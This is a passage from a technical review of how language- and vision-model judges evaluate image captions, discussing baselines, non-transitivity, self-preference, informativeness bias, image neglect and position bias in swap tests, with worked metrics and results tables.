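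Kendall's τ, a second rank correlation, makes the size of these differences easier to see because it counts pairs of models in the same or the opposite order. Of the 91 pairs that fourteen models form, GPT-4o put 9 in the wrong order (τ = 0.802) and the longer-caption rule put 19 (τ = 0.582). Adding a human reference reduced GPT-4o's errors to 7, a small gain for the work of writing the references.

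### CapArena-Auto and the choice of baseline

Cheng and colleagues turned this judge into an automatic benchmark, CapArena-Auto. A new model describes 600 DOCCI images, and GPT-4o, given a human reference, compares each caption with one from a baseline model. The three baselines, GPT-4o, CogVLM2-19B and MiniCPM-V2.6-8B, differ in strength. Against each baseline, a model's score is its wins minus its losses. The published scores run from −100 to 100 in half-point steps, which suggests 200 images per baseline. On that scale, 120 wins, 20 ties and 60 losses would give a score of 30. The final score is the average over the three baselines, and one run costs about $4.

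The resulting ranking correlates with the human one at 0.943. This probably slightly overstates the agreement, since the researchers chose GPT-4o as the judge because it agreed best with these same votes. The leaderboard does show that GPT-4o doesn't simply favor longer captions. Its own captions, averaging 116 words, ranked second among 22 models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked fourth with an average of 417 words and Tencent's Hunyuan model ranked fifteenth with 354.

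Cheng and colleagues do not report swapping or randomising the order of the captions for their judges. If CapArena-Auto always puts the new model's caption in the same position, position bias would raise or lower all the new models' scores together and mostly leave their ranking unchanged. The baselines would be an exception, because each automatically gets 0 against itself. If the order varies at random, the bias would mainly add noise.

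A benchmark with fixed baselines also assumes that a model's results against one opponent predict its results against others. This fails if the judge's preferences are non-transitive, meaning that it prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. For example, a third caption of the dog on the sofa might mention the blanket but call the grey sofa beige. A judge might prefer the short caption to the long one because of the invented bowl, and the long one to the third because each has one error and the long one has more detail. It might still prefer the third to the short one, because the third mentions the blanket and its colour is only slightly wrong.

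In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers model A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. They used text answers written by 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the share was between 20% and 23% however much the models differed in strength.

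When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, no three models formed a cycle, but the choice of baseline still changed the ranking. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama-3-70B (winning 68% of comparisons to GPT-4-Turbo's 67%), but below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus (68% to 72%).

CapArena-Auto's leaderboard has similar cases with captions. Against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −14, far ahead of InternVL2-26B at −38.5. Against MiniCPM, InternVL2-26B led by 57.5 to 48.5. With about 200 comparisons each, the gap against MiniCPM could be chance, but the gap against GPT-4o is too large for that. Human voters put InternVL2-26B slightly above Claude, whereas anyone using GPT-4o as the only baseline would have concluded that Claude was much better.

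People may have non-transitive preferences too. In CapArena, GPT-4o beat Gemini 2.0 Flash with 64% of the votes, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o with 54%. The last figure comes from only 54 votes, so this cycle could easily be due to chance.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.950 to 0.964, with a correction for answer length in both cases. This is a modest gain for a method that needs many comparisons. To reduce the number, Xu and colleagues also tried matching each new model with opponents close to its current estimated strength. That takes about log₂ M opponents for a leaderboard of M models,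 or roughly 4 for 14 models, and gave nearly the same ranking. CapArena-Auto's use of three baselines is a compromise that also needs fewer comparisons than a round-robin, and it at least shows when results differ between baselines.

### Comparing two captions or rating each one

Cheng and colleagues published no figures for the grades they abandoned, but Minni and colleagues directly compared ratings with pairwise choices in a small test. Eight people rated ten short captions from 1 to 5, chose ten times between two captions of the same image, and chose ten times between two image-caption pairs with different images. The researchers converted each person's ratings into preferences, leaving out ties. Two people agreed on 85% of these preferences, 90% of the same-image choices and 95% of the choices between different images.

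The items differed in difficulty, however. In the choices between different images, the two pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points in earlier human ratings, compared with 1.16 for the same-image choices. People agree more easily when the gap is large. Comparing also saved almost no time. A rating took 10.2 seconds and a same-image choice took 9.5. Four people were faster at comparing, and the other four were slower. Reading takes up much of a short task like this, and a comparison doubles the reading. With ten items per task, the study gives at most mild support to Cheng and colleagues' decision.

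The evidence on language-model judges is better, though mixed. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) reran several judges on 5,599 of the CapArena votes but had them score each caption separately. GPT-4o, given the image and a human reference, agreed with 55.4% of the votes. That is worse than always choosing the longer caption, and about seven points below the 62.7% Cheng and colleagues obtained by showing GPT-4o both captions together. The prompts differed, and a scoring judge needs a threshold for calling two scores a tie, so separate scoring may not account for the whole gap.

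LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained specifically for judging, did much better with separate scores. It agreed with 64.0% of the votes, and its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.987. Both were the best results on their measures, so a judge trained to score evidently doesn't need to compare captions directly.

### Checking details one at a time

Ananthram and colleagues reran these judges to test PoSh, a rival metric that breaks the judgment into small questions instead of asking for an overall verdict. A program turns both the caption and a human reference into scene graphs, which list objects with their attributes and relations (for example, a dog that is brown, asleep and on a sofa). A language model with 14 billion parameters then rates from 1 to 5 how clearly each item of the caption appears in the reference, and each item of the reference in the caption. Averaging the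 first set of ratings measures mistakes, and averaging the second measures omissions.

Suppose the main objects in the reference for the sofa photograph are the dog, the sofa, the laptop and the blanket. The short caption mentions three of these four and no other objects. The long caption mentions all four but adds a water bowl, so the reference confirms four of its five objects. PoSh marks the exact words that contain the error, which a plain verdict does not do. But PoSh does not use the image, so if the reference had left out the blanket, PoSh would count that as a mistake too.

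Ananthram and colleagues tested PoSh on descriptions of artworks, using 600 pairwise judgments by art history students. PoSh picked the better description in 70.7% of cases, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5 given only the reference and 67.3% for GPT-4o. Choosing the longer description was right in only 38.0% of cases. Whether length is a useful or misleading clue therefore depends on which models in a set write the longer captions.

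PoSh did less well on the CapArena votes, agreeing with 59.2% of them, barely more than the 58.7% for choosing the longer caption in the same rerun. But its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.931, against 0.710 for length. PoSh's errors on single pairs were apparently spread fairly evenly across the models, like those of judge X.

A further experiment shows how PoSh weighs omissions against mistakes. When the researchers trained a captioning model to maximise its PoSh score, human raters found fewer omissions but more mistakes than after ordinary training, and slightly preferred the result overall. The comparison used only 40 pairs, but the change was in the opposite direction to that in *ClaimDiff-RL*, where training on overall scores made captions safer and shorter.

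### Favouring relatives

A judge can agree closely with human votes overall and still treat particular models unfairly, and the obvious ones to check are models related to the judge. Koyama and colleagues, whose 12 VLMs all favoured their own short captions, also looked for preferences between models by comparing the scores that different judges gave the same captioning model, after adjusting for each judge's strictness. A positive value means that a judge rated the model higher than the other judges did. With 12 judges, values can reach about 3.3.

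Without references, InternVL2.5-8B had a value of 3.03 for its own captions, close to the maximum, and GPT-4o had 1.08. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper who was not in the image. Most other judges gave that caption less than their usual score.

Bias towards models of the same family was weaker but visible. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 values for one model judging another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with values of 1.40 and 1.30, possibly because they were built with parts of it or with data derived from the earlier models. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other, so checking company names is not enough to rule out this bias.

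To reduce this preference, Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of several judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. Adding only InternVL2.5-8B to GPT-4o raised the preference slightly, to 1.31, while a panel of five models reduced it to 0.15. The panel's rank correlation with human ratings was almost the same as GPT-4o's on one dataset of short captions (56.4 against 56.1), but lower on another (59.0 against 61.5). Running five judges also costs more than running one. A panel that votes on pairs of detailed captions might work in the same way, but the study did not test one.

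CapArena-Auto uses GPT-4o as judge, baseline and contestant. The leaderboard shows no obvious bias by GPT-4o toward its own captions, since it scored Gemini 1.5 Pro above itself when captions were compared with those of each of the other two baselines. A bias of a few points would be hard to detect this way.

### Favouring detail that the image does not support

A judge can also prefer an answer that invents details. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. One answer stated this, while the other invented a name and claimed to have read it on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, even though the same model correctly answered that the name could not be determined when it was asked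 the question directly.

They call this informativeness bias, a preference for the more informative answer whether or not the image supports it. To measure it, they had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative, then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. On one benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge matched the human choice in 85.3% of cases when people preferred the more informative answer, and in 26.3% when they preferred the other. People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs, so overall accuracy was still 66.5%. Removing the image lowered overall accuracy by just one percentage point.

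Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the same model sorted the pairs and judged them. But other judges showed a gap too, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a difference of 40.6 points. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's difference fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Length therefore explains only some of the gap, and an instruction to ignore length would not solve the problem.

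Having the judge write its own answer first, as Lu and colleagues do in WildVision, lowered accuracy for five of eight judges on one benchmark and raised it for six of eight on the other. The judges tended to reject correct details that were missing from their own answers.

Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this by starting from the candidate answers. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one text that keeps all valid details, and then compares each original with that text. BIRCH raised accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on the first benchmark. Running time about doubled in the one model they timed. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o agreed with people only 45.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative answer.

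For the sofa photograph, the merged text would be the long caption without the water bowl. Compared with that text, the long caption has one false addition and the short one lacks several details. BIRCH would draw the judge's attention to the bowl but would not settle how much it should count. Unlike an answer, a detailed caption is meant to supply detail, so a preference for detail is a bias only when the detail is false.

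### Judges newer than CapArena

The captioning models and judges in CapArena date from early 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed them. GPT-5, which Ananthram and colleagues tested in 2025, appears to be the newest judge with a published result on CapArena's human votes. It scored each caption separately and was given the reference but not the image. It agreed with 59.1% of the votes, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.956 with the human ranking. There seems to be no comparable figure for any model released in 2026.

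What exists for more recent judges is indirect. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on answers to questions about images. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, and then scored it again after the researchers had replaced the image with a black one or an unrelated one. A judge that relies on the image should lower its score. They measured the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

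(first score − second score) / (first score − 1)

An increase counts as zero.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |

An answer that GPT-5.1 first scored 9 would drop to about 7.5 with a black image and 6.6 with the wrong photograph. Some newer judges therefore still show the neglect of images that Zou and colleagues describe, and a model's general ability is a poor predictor of which ones do.

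Lee and colleagues repeated the test for three judges with the option to abstain, since a judge may have good reason not to mark down an answer it cannot check. The overall results barely changed. Telling judges to inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn helped somewhat. The overall score, which also includes other kinds of disturbance, rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini.

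LLaVA-Critic-72B ranks near the bottom on this test, although it agreed with the CapArena votes better than any other judge. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ and LLaVA-Critic-72B had a human reference for every image in CapArena. They mean that a judge can rank captioning models almost exactly as people do without relying much on the photographs.

That could matter more as captioning models improve. When the competing models are all strong, most pairs resemble CapArena's level 4, where GPT-4o matched 55.7% of the human votes and the rule of picking the longer caption matched 52.1%. The captions in such pairs often differ only in single details, which a judge can settle only by looking at the image.

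## Experiments that swap the order of the candidates

Swapping the order of the captions tests whether a judge's choice depends on their positions in the prompt. For the two sofa captions, a program shows the judge the photograph with the short caption as Caption 1 and the long one as Caption 2, then swaps the captions in a separate call. If the judge answers "Caption 1" and then "Caption 2", it has picked the short caption both times. If it answers "Caption 1" both times, it has picked whichever caption came first.

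### Measuring consistency and direction

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures for such tests. Repetition stability describes how far the judge repeats itself when nothing changes. The judge receives an identical prompt several times, and the researchers take the share of its most frequent verdict:

repetition stability = average over all prompts of (runs with the most frequent verdict / all runs)

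A judge that answers "Caption 1" in two of three runs scores 0.67 on that prompt.

Position consistency, the measure Zheng and colleagues used, counts pairs with the same winner, or a tie, in both orders:

position consistency = consistent pairs / all pairs

Preference fairness adds the direction of the inconsistent pairs. Let F be the number of pairs won by the first position and S the number won by the second. (If the judge declares a tie in one order only, the pair goes to the position that won in the other.) Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and subtract:

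raw score = S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S)

They then rescale the result to run from −1, where the first position wins every pair, to 1, where the second position does.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of captions in both orders. It chooses the same caption both times on 70 pairs, so its position consistency is 0.70. On the other 30, it chooses whichever caption comes first on 24 pairs and whichever comes second on 6, which are shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The raw score is 6 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −18, which rescales to a preference fairness of −0.18. The negative sign means that the judge favors the first position.

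Because S² − F² equals (S − F) × (S + F), the raw score always simplifies to S − F. Preference fairness is therefore the difference between two shares, here 6% and 24%. A reader who has both consistency and fairness can recover those shares. The second position's share, for example, is (1 − consistency + fairness) / 2, or (0.30 − 0.18) / 2 = 0.06.

Random variation can also produce inconsistent pairs. A judge whose choices don't depend on order, but who prefers the same caption with a probability of only 90% in every call, will contradict itself on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. Those contradictions should split about evenly between the two positions, which gives a fairness near zero. In the example above, the split was 24 to 6. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 700 tests, so position is the likelier explanation.

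### Early findings from 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran the swap test on their 80 pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers and concluded that most judges favour the first position. The most extreme case was Claude-v1, which, with the default prompt, favoured the first answer on 75.0% of the pairs and the second answer on none.

However, part of this effect came from the name "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, the model favoured the first answer on 11.2% of the pairs and the second on 28.7%. Its fairness score, on the measure of Shi and colleagues, went from −0.75 to about +0.18, so the renaming reversed the apparent direction of the bias.

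A month earlier, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had reported opposite position biases in two judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The judges compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with those of two other models on 80 questions.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate in first position | Vicuna's win rate in second position | Conflicting verdicts |
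|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

GPT-4 tended to favor the candidate in the first position, while ChatGPT strongly favored the one in the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna almost never beat ChatGPT in one order but usually beat it in the other, so the conclusion from a single order would have depended on which one was run.

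Even so, some later work repeated only the finding that judges favor the first position. *Amulet* (2025), which tests judges on long conversations, cites Zheng and colleagues for the claim that models "tend to pick the first presented option" and defines position bias that way. The mistake did no harm there, because the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a judgment as correct only if the judge picked the better response both times. It would matter to anyone who tried to compensate for the bias by always putting the stronger model second.

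### Fifteen judges on two kinds of task

Shi and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B, for a total of 2,400 pairs. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, each judge compared ten models with a human baseline, for a total of 1,120 pairs. To measure repetition stability, they ran a smaller sample of prompts three times each. They also tested seven additional open models, two of which are at the end of this table.

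| Judge | MT-Bench stability | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench stability | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
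| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.93 | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

These results don't support a general rule that judges favour the first position. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 main judges favoured the second position, though three did so by no more than 0.02. The strongest first-position preference among the 15 on either benchmark was −0.13, and the strongest second-position preference was 0.75.

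The direction of the bias also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench but favoured the second position on DevBench. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo were equally balanced on MT-Bench but differed on DevBench. A swap test on chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge will treat captions, even if it finds no bias. In the clearest case, Llama 4 Scout did fairly well on MT-Bench but chose the candidate in second position on about 88% of DevBench pairs, with a stability of 0.98.

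Some of the difference between the benchmarks may arise because only one of the two prompts allowed ties, and a tie option gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. The paper contradicts itself about which prompt allowed them.

### Closer candidates, more bias

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent when the two candidates were close in quality. They calculated each model's win rate against the baseline, counting inconsistent pairs as half a win, and used its distance from 50% as the quality gap. For every judge, position consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose as the win rate moved away in either direction.

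Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If a judge is consistent on only 30% of a model's pairs, the other 70% count as half wins, so the model's win rate cannot exceed 30 + 35 = 65%. Low consistency therefore keeps the measured gap small, whatever the real difference in quality.

Other evidence supports the conclusion, however. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave far fewer conflicting verdicts when Vicuna faced the much weaker Alpaca than when it faced ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues also found fewer conflicts when the scores of the two responses were further apart. That finding does not depend on Shi and colleagues' own definition of the gap.

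For captions, this means a judge may show little position bias on easy pairs, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 in CapArena, and much more on pairs of strong models. A swap test should therefore use captions from the models that the ranking has to separate. Candidate length seems less important. In Shi and colleagues' regressions, it had no clear effect on consistency and only a very small effect on fairness.

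Judges were less consistent when they saw more candidates at once. Four judges had to pick the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in every position. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with two answers to 0.68 with three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. A judge has more chances to be inconsistent across three orders than across two, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but they give no reason to replace pairs of captions with longer lists.

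### Newer judges and the second position

In *BayesJudge* (October 2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders. Summaries are a better stand-in for captions than chatbot answers are, because the judge has to check them against a source. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 articles. They set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation low.

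| Judge | Second position won both times | First position won both times | Other changes | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 | 113 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 273 | 27 | 29 | 671 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 38 | 36 | 858 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 79.4% of the pairs. At most 92 of its 1,000 verdicts favoured the same summary after the order was swapped. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, but on far fewer pairs.

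These counts need to be read against the total number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculate their percentages from the changed verdicts only, which gives 87.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 83.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Those percentages make the two judges look almost equally biased, although the second position decided nearly three times as many pairs for Claude.

The researchers' description of DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively free of position bias is nearly right, but the split of 68 to 38 suggests a slight bias toward the second position. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 200 tests. Many pairs share an article or a summary, so the evidence for the bias is weaker than that.

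Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for running both orders. Leave ties aside and take the log-odds that the judge picks caption A, which means the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. In a simplified form of their model,

log-odds with A first = quality + position

log-odds with A second = quality − position

If A wins 90% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, its log-odds of winning are 2.20 and 0. Their average, 1.10, is the part due to quality, and half their difference, also 1.10, is the part due to position. Without position bias, A would win 75% of the time. An experiment that only showed A first would give a win rate of 90%, with no way to tell how much of it was due to position.

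GPT-4o-mini did not always lean toward the second position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it gave most of its verdicts to the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could easily produce. These counts are weaker evidence of position bias than verdicts on pairs judged in both orders, because the better responses might have stood first more often. Still, the GPT-4o-mini results fit the pattern in Shi and colleagues' data, where the same judge could favor the first position on one task and the second on another.

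Both tests used small, inexpensive models as judges. There seem to be no published swap counts for the strongest models of late 2026, or for any 2026 model on detailed captions of photographs.

### Separating position from chance

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often a judge changes its verdict when the order stays the same. Four judges compared text answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline, ten times each on identical prompts. The model versions stayed fixed and the temperature was 0, which many researchers expect to make verdicts repeatable. (Ayyagari suspects that the remaining variation comes from the way cloud servers process requests together.)

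The flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs of runs. If the judge picks the baseline in seven runs and the other answer in three, 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate for that item is 47%. Averaged over 5,000 comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2, the rates were as follows:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
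| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one deviating verdict on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard items, and on those items two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges, at 34% to 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many items received inconsistent verdicts.

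Judges sometimes change their verdicts when the same prompt is simply repeated, so only the changes beyond that rate are due to position. Bellibatlu and colleagues made this subtraction for rewording, and Shi and colleagues' figures permit a rough version for swaps. With three runs per prompt, a repetition stability of 0.97 means that two runs disagree about 6% of the time, provided that the runs never split three ways. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had that stability and was inconsistent on 18% of the swapped pairs, so chance could explain about a third of its inconsistency. The rates under repetition and swapping were close to 0% and 24% for GPT-4o, and about 22% and 43% for Claude 3 Haiku. All three judges show position bias, but "one minus consistency" overstates it, especially for weaker judges.

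Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's study but shows the most position bias in Zhang and colleagues' test. The tasks and prompts differed, but the results are compatible because a judge that chooses mostly by position can still give almost identical answers when the same comparison is repeated.

Ayyagari also ran a small swap test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each compared answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 80 prompts. Each judge made ten runs per order. With both judges, the same model won overall in every run, whichever came first. Flip rates were also similar in the two orders, at 2.86% and 2.89% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

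Ayyagari concludes from this that position bias is ruled out for this pair of models, which goes too far. The result shows that position did not outweigh the difference between the two models. A model could win 85% of comparisons in one position and 60% in the other, a difference of 25 percentage points, and still be the overall winner in both. Similar flip rates show only that the judge was equally steady in both orders. Ayyagari chose the models from different tiers and acknowledges that a pair closer to a tie might behave differently.

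Random variation had little effect on the overall ranking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less reliable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the comparisons between runs. Position bias is harder to rule out because the baseline always came first in the main experiment. This fixed order could shift the win rates of all ten models together, as a fixed order could in CapArena-Auto.

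### Captions of charts

The swap experiment closest to photo captioning uses charts. *Judging the Judges* by Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), not the paper of the same title by Shi and colleagues, tested 13 open VLMs with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The judges saw a chart with two texts by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku and had to choose the better text or declare a tie.

The judges evaluated answers to open questions about charts, basic captions that described a chart's construction (such as its type, title and axes), and captions that described its statistics and trends. The test sets contained about 1,100 questions and 1,200 captions of each kind. The researchers varied the criterion (factual correctness, informativeness, relevance or overall quality) and ran each judge with and without a human reference.

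Laskar and colleagues required the judges to answer in JSON, with the better model in one field and an explanation in the next. They measured the judges' agreement with two larger judges, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, and counted every unreadable verdict as wrong. They tested for position bias by swapping the two texts and checking whether the decision changed, and for length bias by checking whether the judge's wrong choices were related to length. Lower scores are better on both bias measures.

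| Judge | Agreement, answers | Agreement, basic captions | Agreement, trend captions | Correct format | Position bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 79.5 | 79.1 | 77.1 | 99.7 | 39.6 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 98.9 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 71.6 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 97.6 | 79.2 | 64.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 64.5 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 95.9 | 35.9 | 24.5 |
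| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.9 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 98.6 | 35.8 | 21.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 60.1 | 68.1 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 42.5 | 21.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-3.8B | 50.7 | 69.5 | 49.5 | 83.3 | 59.6 | 69.8 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6-8B | 66.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 90.3 | 45.5 | 37.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 47.7 | 47.1 | 54.8 | 96.7 | 50.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.0 | 27.2 | 3.0 | 78.9 | 71.9 | 55.1 |
| Idefics-9B | 20.3 | 20.9 | 24.3 | 35.0 | – | – |
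| PaliGemma-3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

All figures are percentages. The last three columns are averages over all the datasets, not just those for captions. PaliGemma and ChartGemma never produced the required JSON, so their 0% agreement doesn't measure how well they can compare captions.

Even the least order-sensitive judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, changed its decision on 35.8% of the pairs. Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers ran the models with default settings and did not measure how often verdicts changed without a swap. But a judge that ignored order and chose among the three possible verdicts at random would change its answer on at most two thirds of the pairs. LLaVA-Next and XGen-MM changed theirs on 77.0% and 79.2%, so they must have been responding to position. The paper does not report which position each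 judge preferred.

The same two judges have some of the highest agreement figures in the table, which should not be possible in a balanced test. XGen-MM was consistent on only about 21% of the pairs. On the rest, it changed its choice when the order was swapped, so at most one of its two verdicts could be right. If the figures cover the same pairs, its agreement averaged over both orders could not exceed 21% plus half of 79%, or about 60%, but Laskar and colleagues report 71% to 75%. Perhaps the better text was usually in the position this judge favours, or GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B had a similar position preference. In either case, measuring agreement in a single order can make a biased judge look accurate.

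In one example of this bias, LLaVA-Critic-7B compared two captions for a chart of the number of hospital beds in Poland. One caption describes a steady rise to around 200,000 beds in 2016, and the other describes a slight fall in the United States from 250,000 to 246,000. The model chose "Model A" in both orders. Its first explanation was that the chart showed a steady increase and that the claim of a stable number was wrong. After the swap, its explanation was that the number had been stable and that the claim of an increase was wrong. Each explanation sounds plausible when read alone. As in CLAIR, the verdict came before the explanation in the JSON output, so the explanation could not improve the verdict.

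LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest agreement with the reference judges but also the strongest length bias. In one case it preferred a caption that listed Super Bowl payments year by year over a much shorter one, although the prompt called for conciseness. Its lead depends on the choice of reference judge. On trend captions, it agreed with the larger LLaVA-Critic-70B 85.1% of the time but with GPT-4o only 69.0%. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternLM-XComposer agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often, at 69.6% and 69.7%.

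None of these figures measures agreement with people. As a check, two of the paper's authors rated 100 of the texts on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by 0.93 points on average, and from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81. These differences are large for a five-point scale, so the reference verdicts are uncertain too.

In a separate test, the judges had to pick which of two responses followed detailed instructions on format, length and structure. The researchers used a more lenient program to read the verdicts for this test. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained for judging, was right 45.5% of the time, compared with 93.5% for mPLUG-Owl3-7B and 87.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B. A model trained for judging may therefore be a poor choice when the prompt contains specific rules, such as a limit on caption length.

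The judges in this study are small and date from early 2025 or before. A judge can settle many disagreements about a chart by checking its exact values, while a photograph leaves more room for interpretation. If closely matched candidates increase position bias, photo captions could be harder for these judges than chart captions, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

### The order of sentences within a caption

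The order of sentences within a detailed caption might also affect judging. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) collected about 104,000 sentences from captions by several VLMs and had people mark each one as correct or incorrect. VLMs then scored every sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the image. They tended to rate sentences from the beginning of a caption as correct, whether or not they were.

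This effect differs from the position bias in a swap test because each model saw only the image and a single sentence, and had no information about where in the caption the sentence had stood. The effect must therefore come from the sentences themselves. Opening sentences often name the main subject and setting, and an error in such a sentence may be easy to overlook when the rest of it is accurate. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require moving the same sentence to different places in a caption that the judge reads as a whole.

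The study also suggests why position could matter more as captioning models improve. Saito and colleagues calculated how often a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 79.8% and GPT-4o 65.9%, but none of the 21 tested models exceeded 62.2% on sentences written by Gemini 3 Pro. If a judge cannot find the error in either of two strong captions, it has little basis for choosing between them besides style, length and position.

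Swapping the two captions would reveal the effect of position in such a case, but not a tendency to trust opening sentences, because the sentences within each caption stay in the same order.

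## Explanations of position bias and ways to correct it

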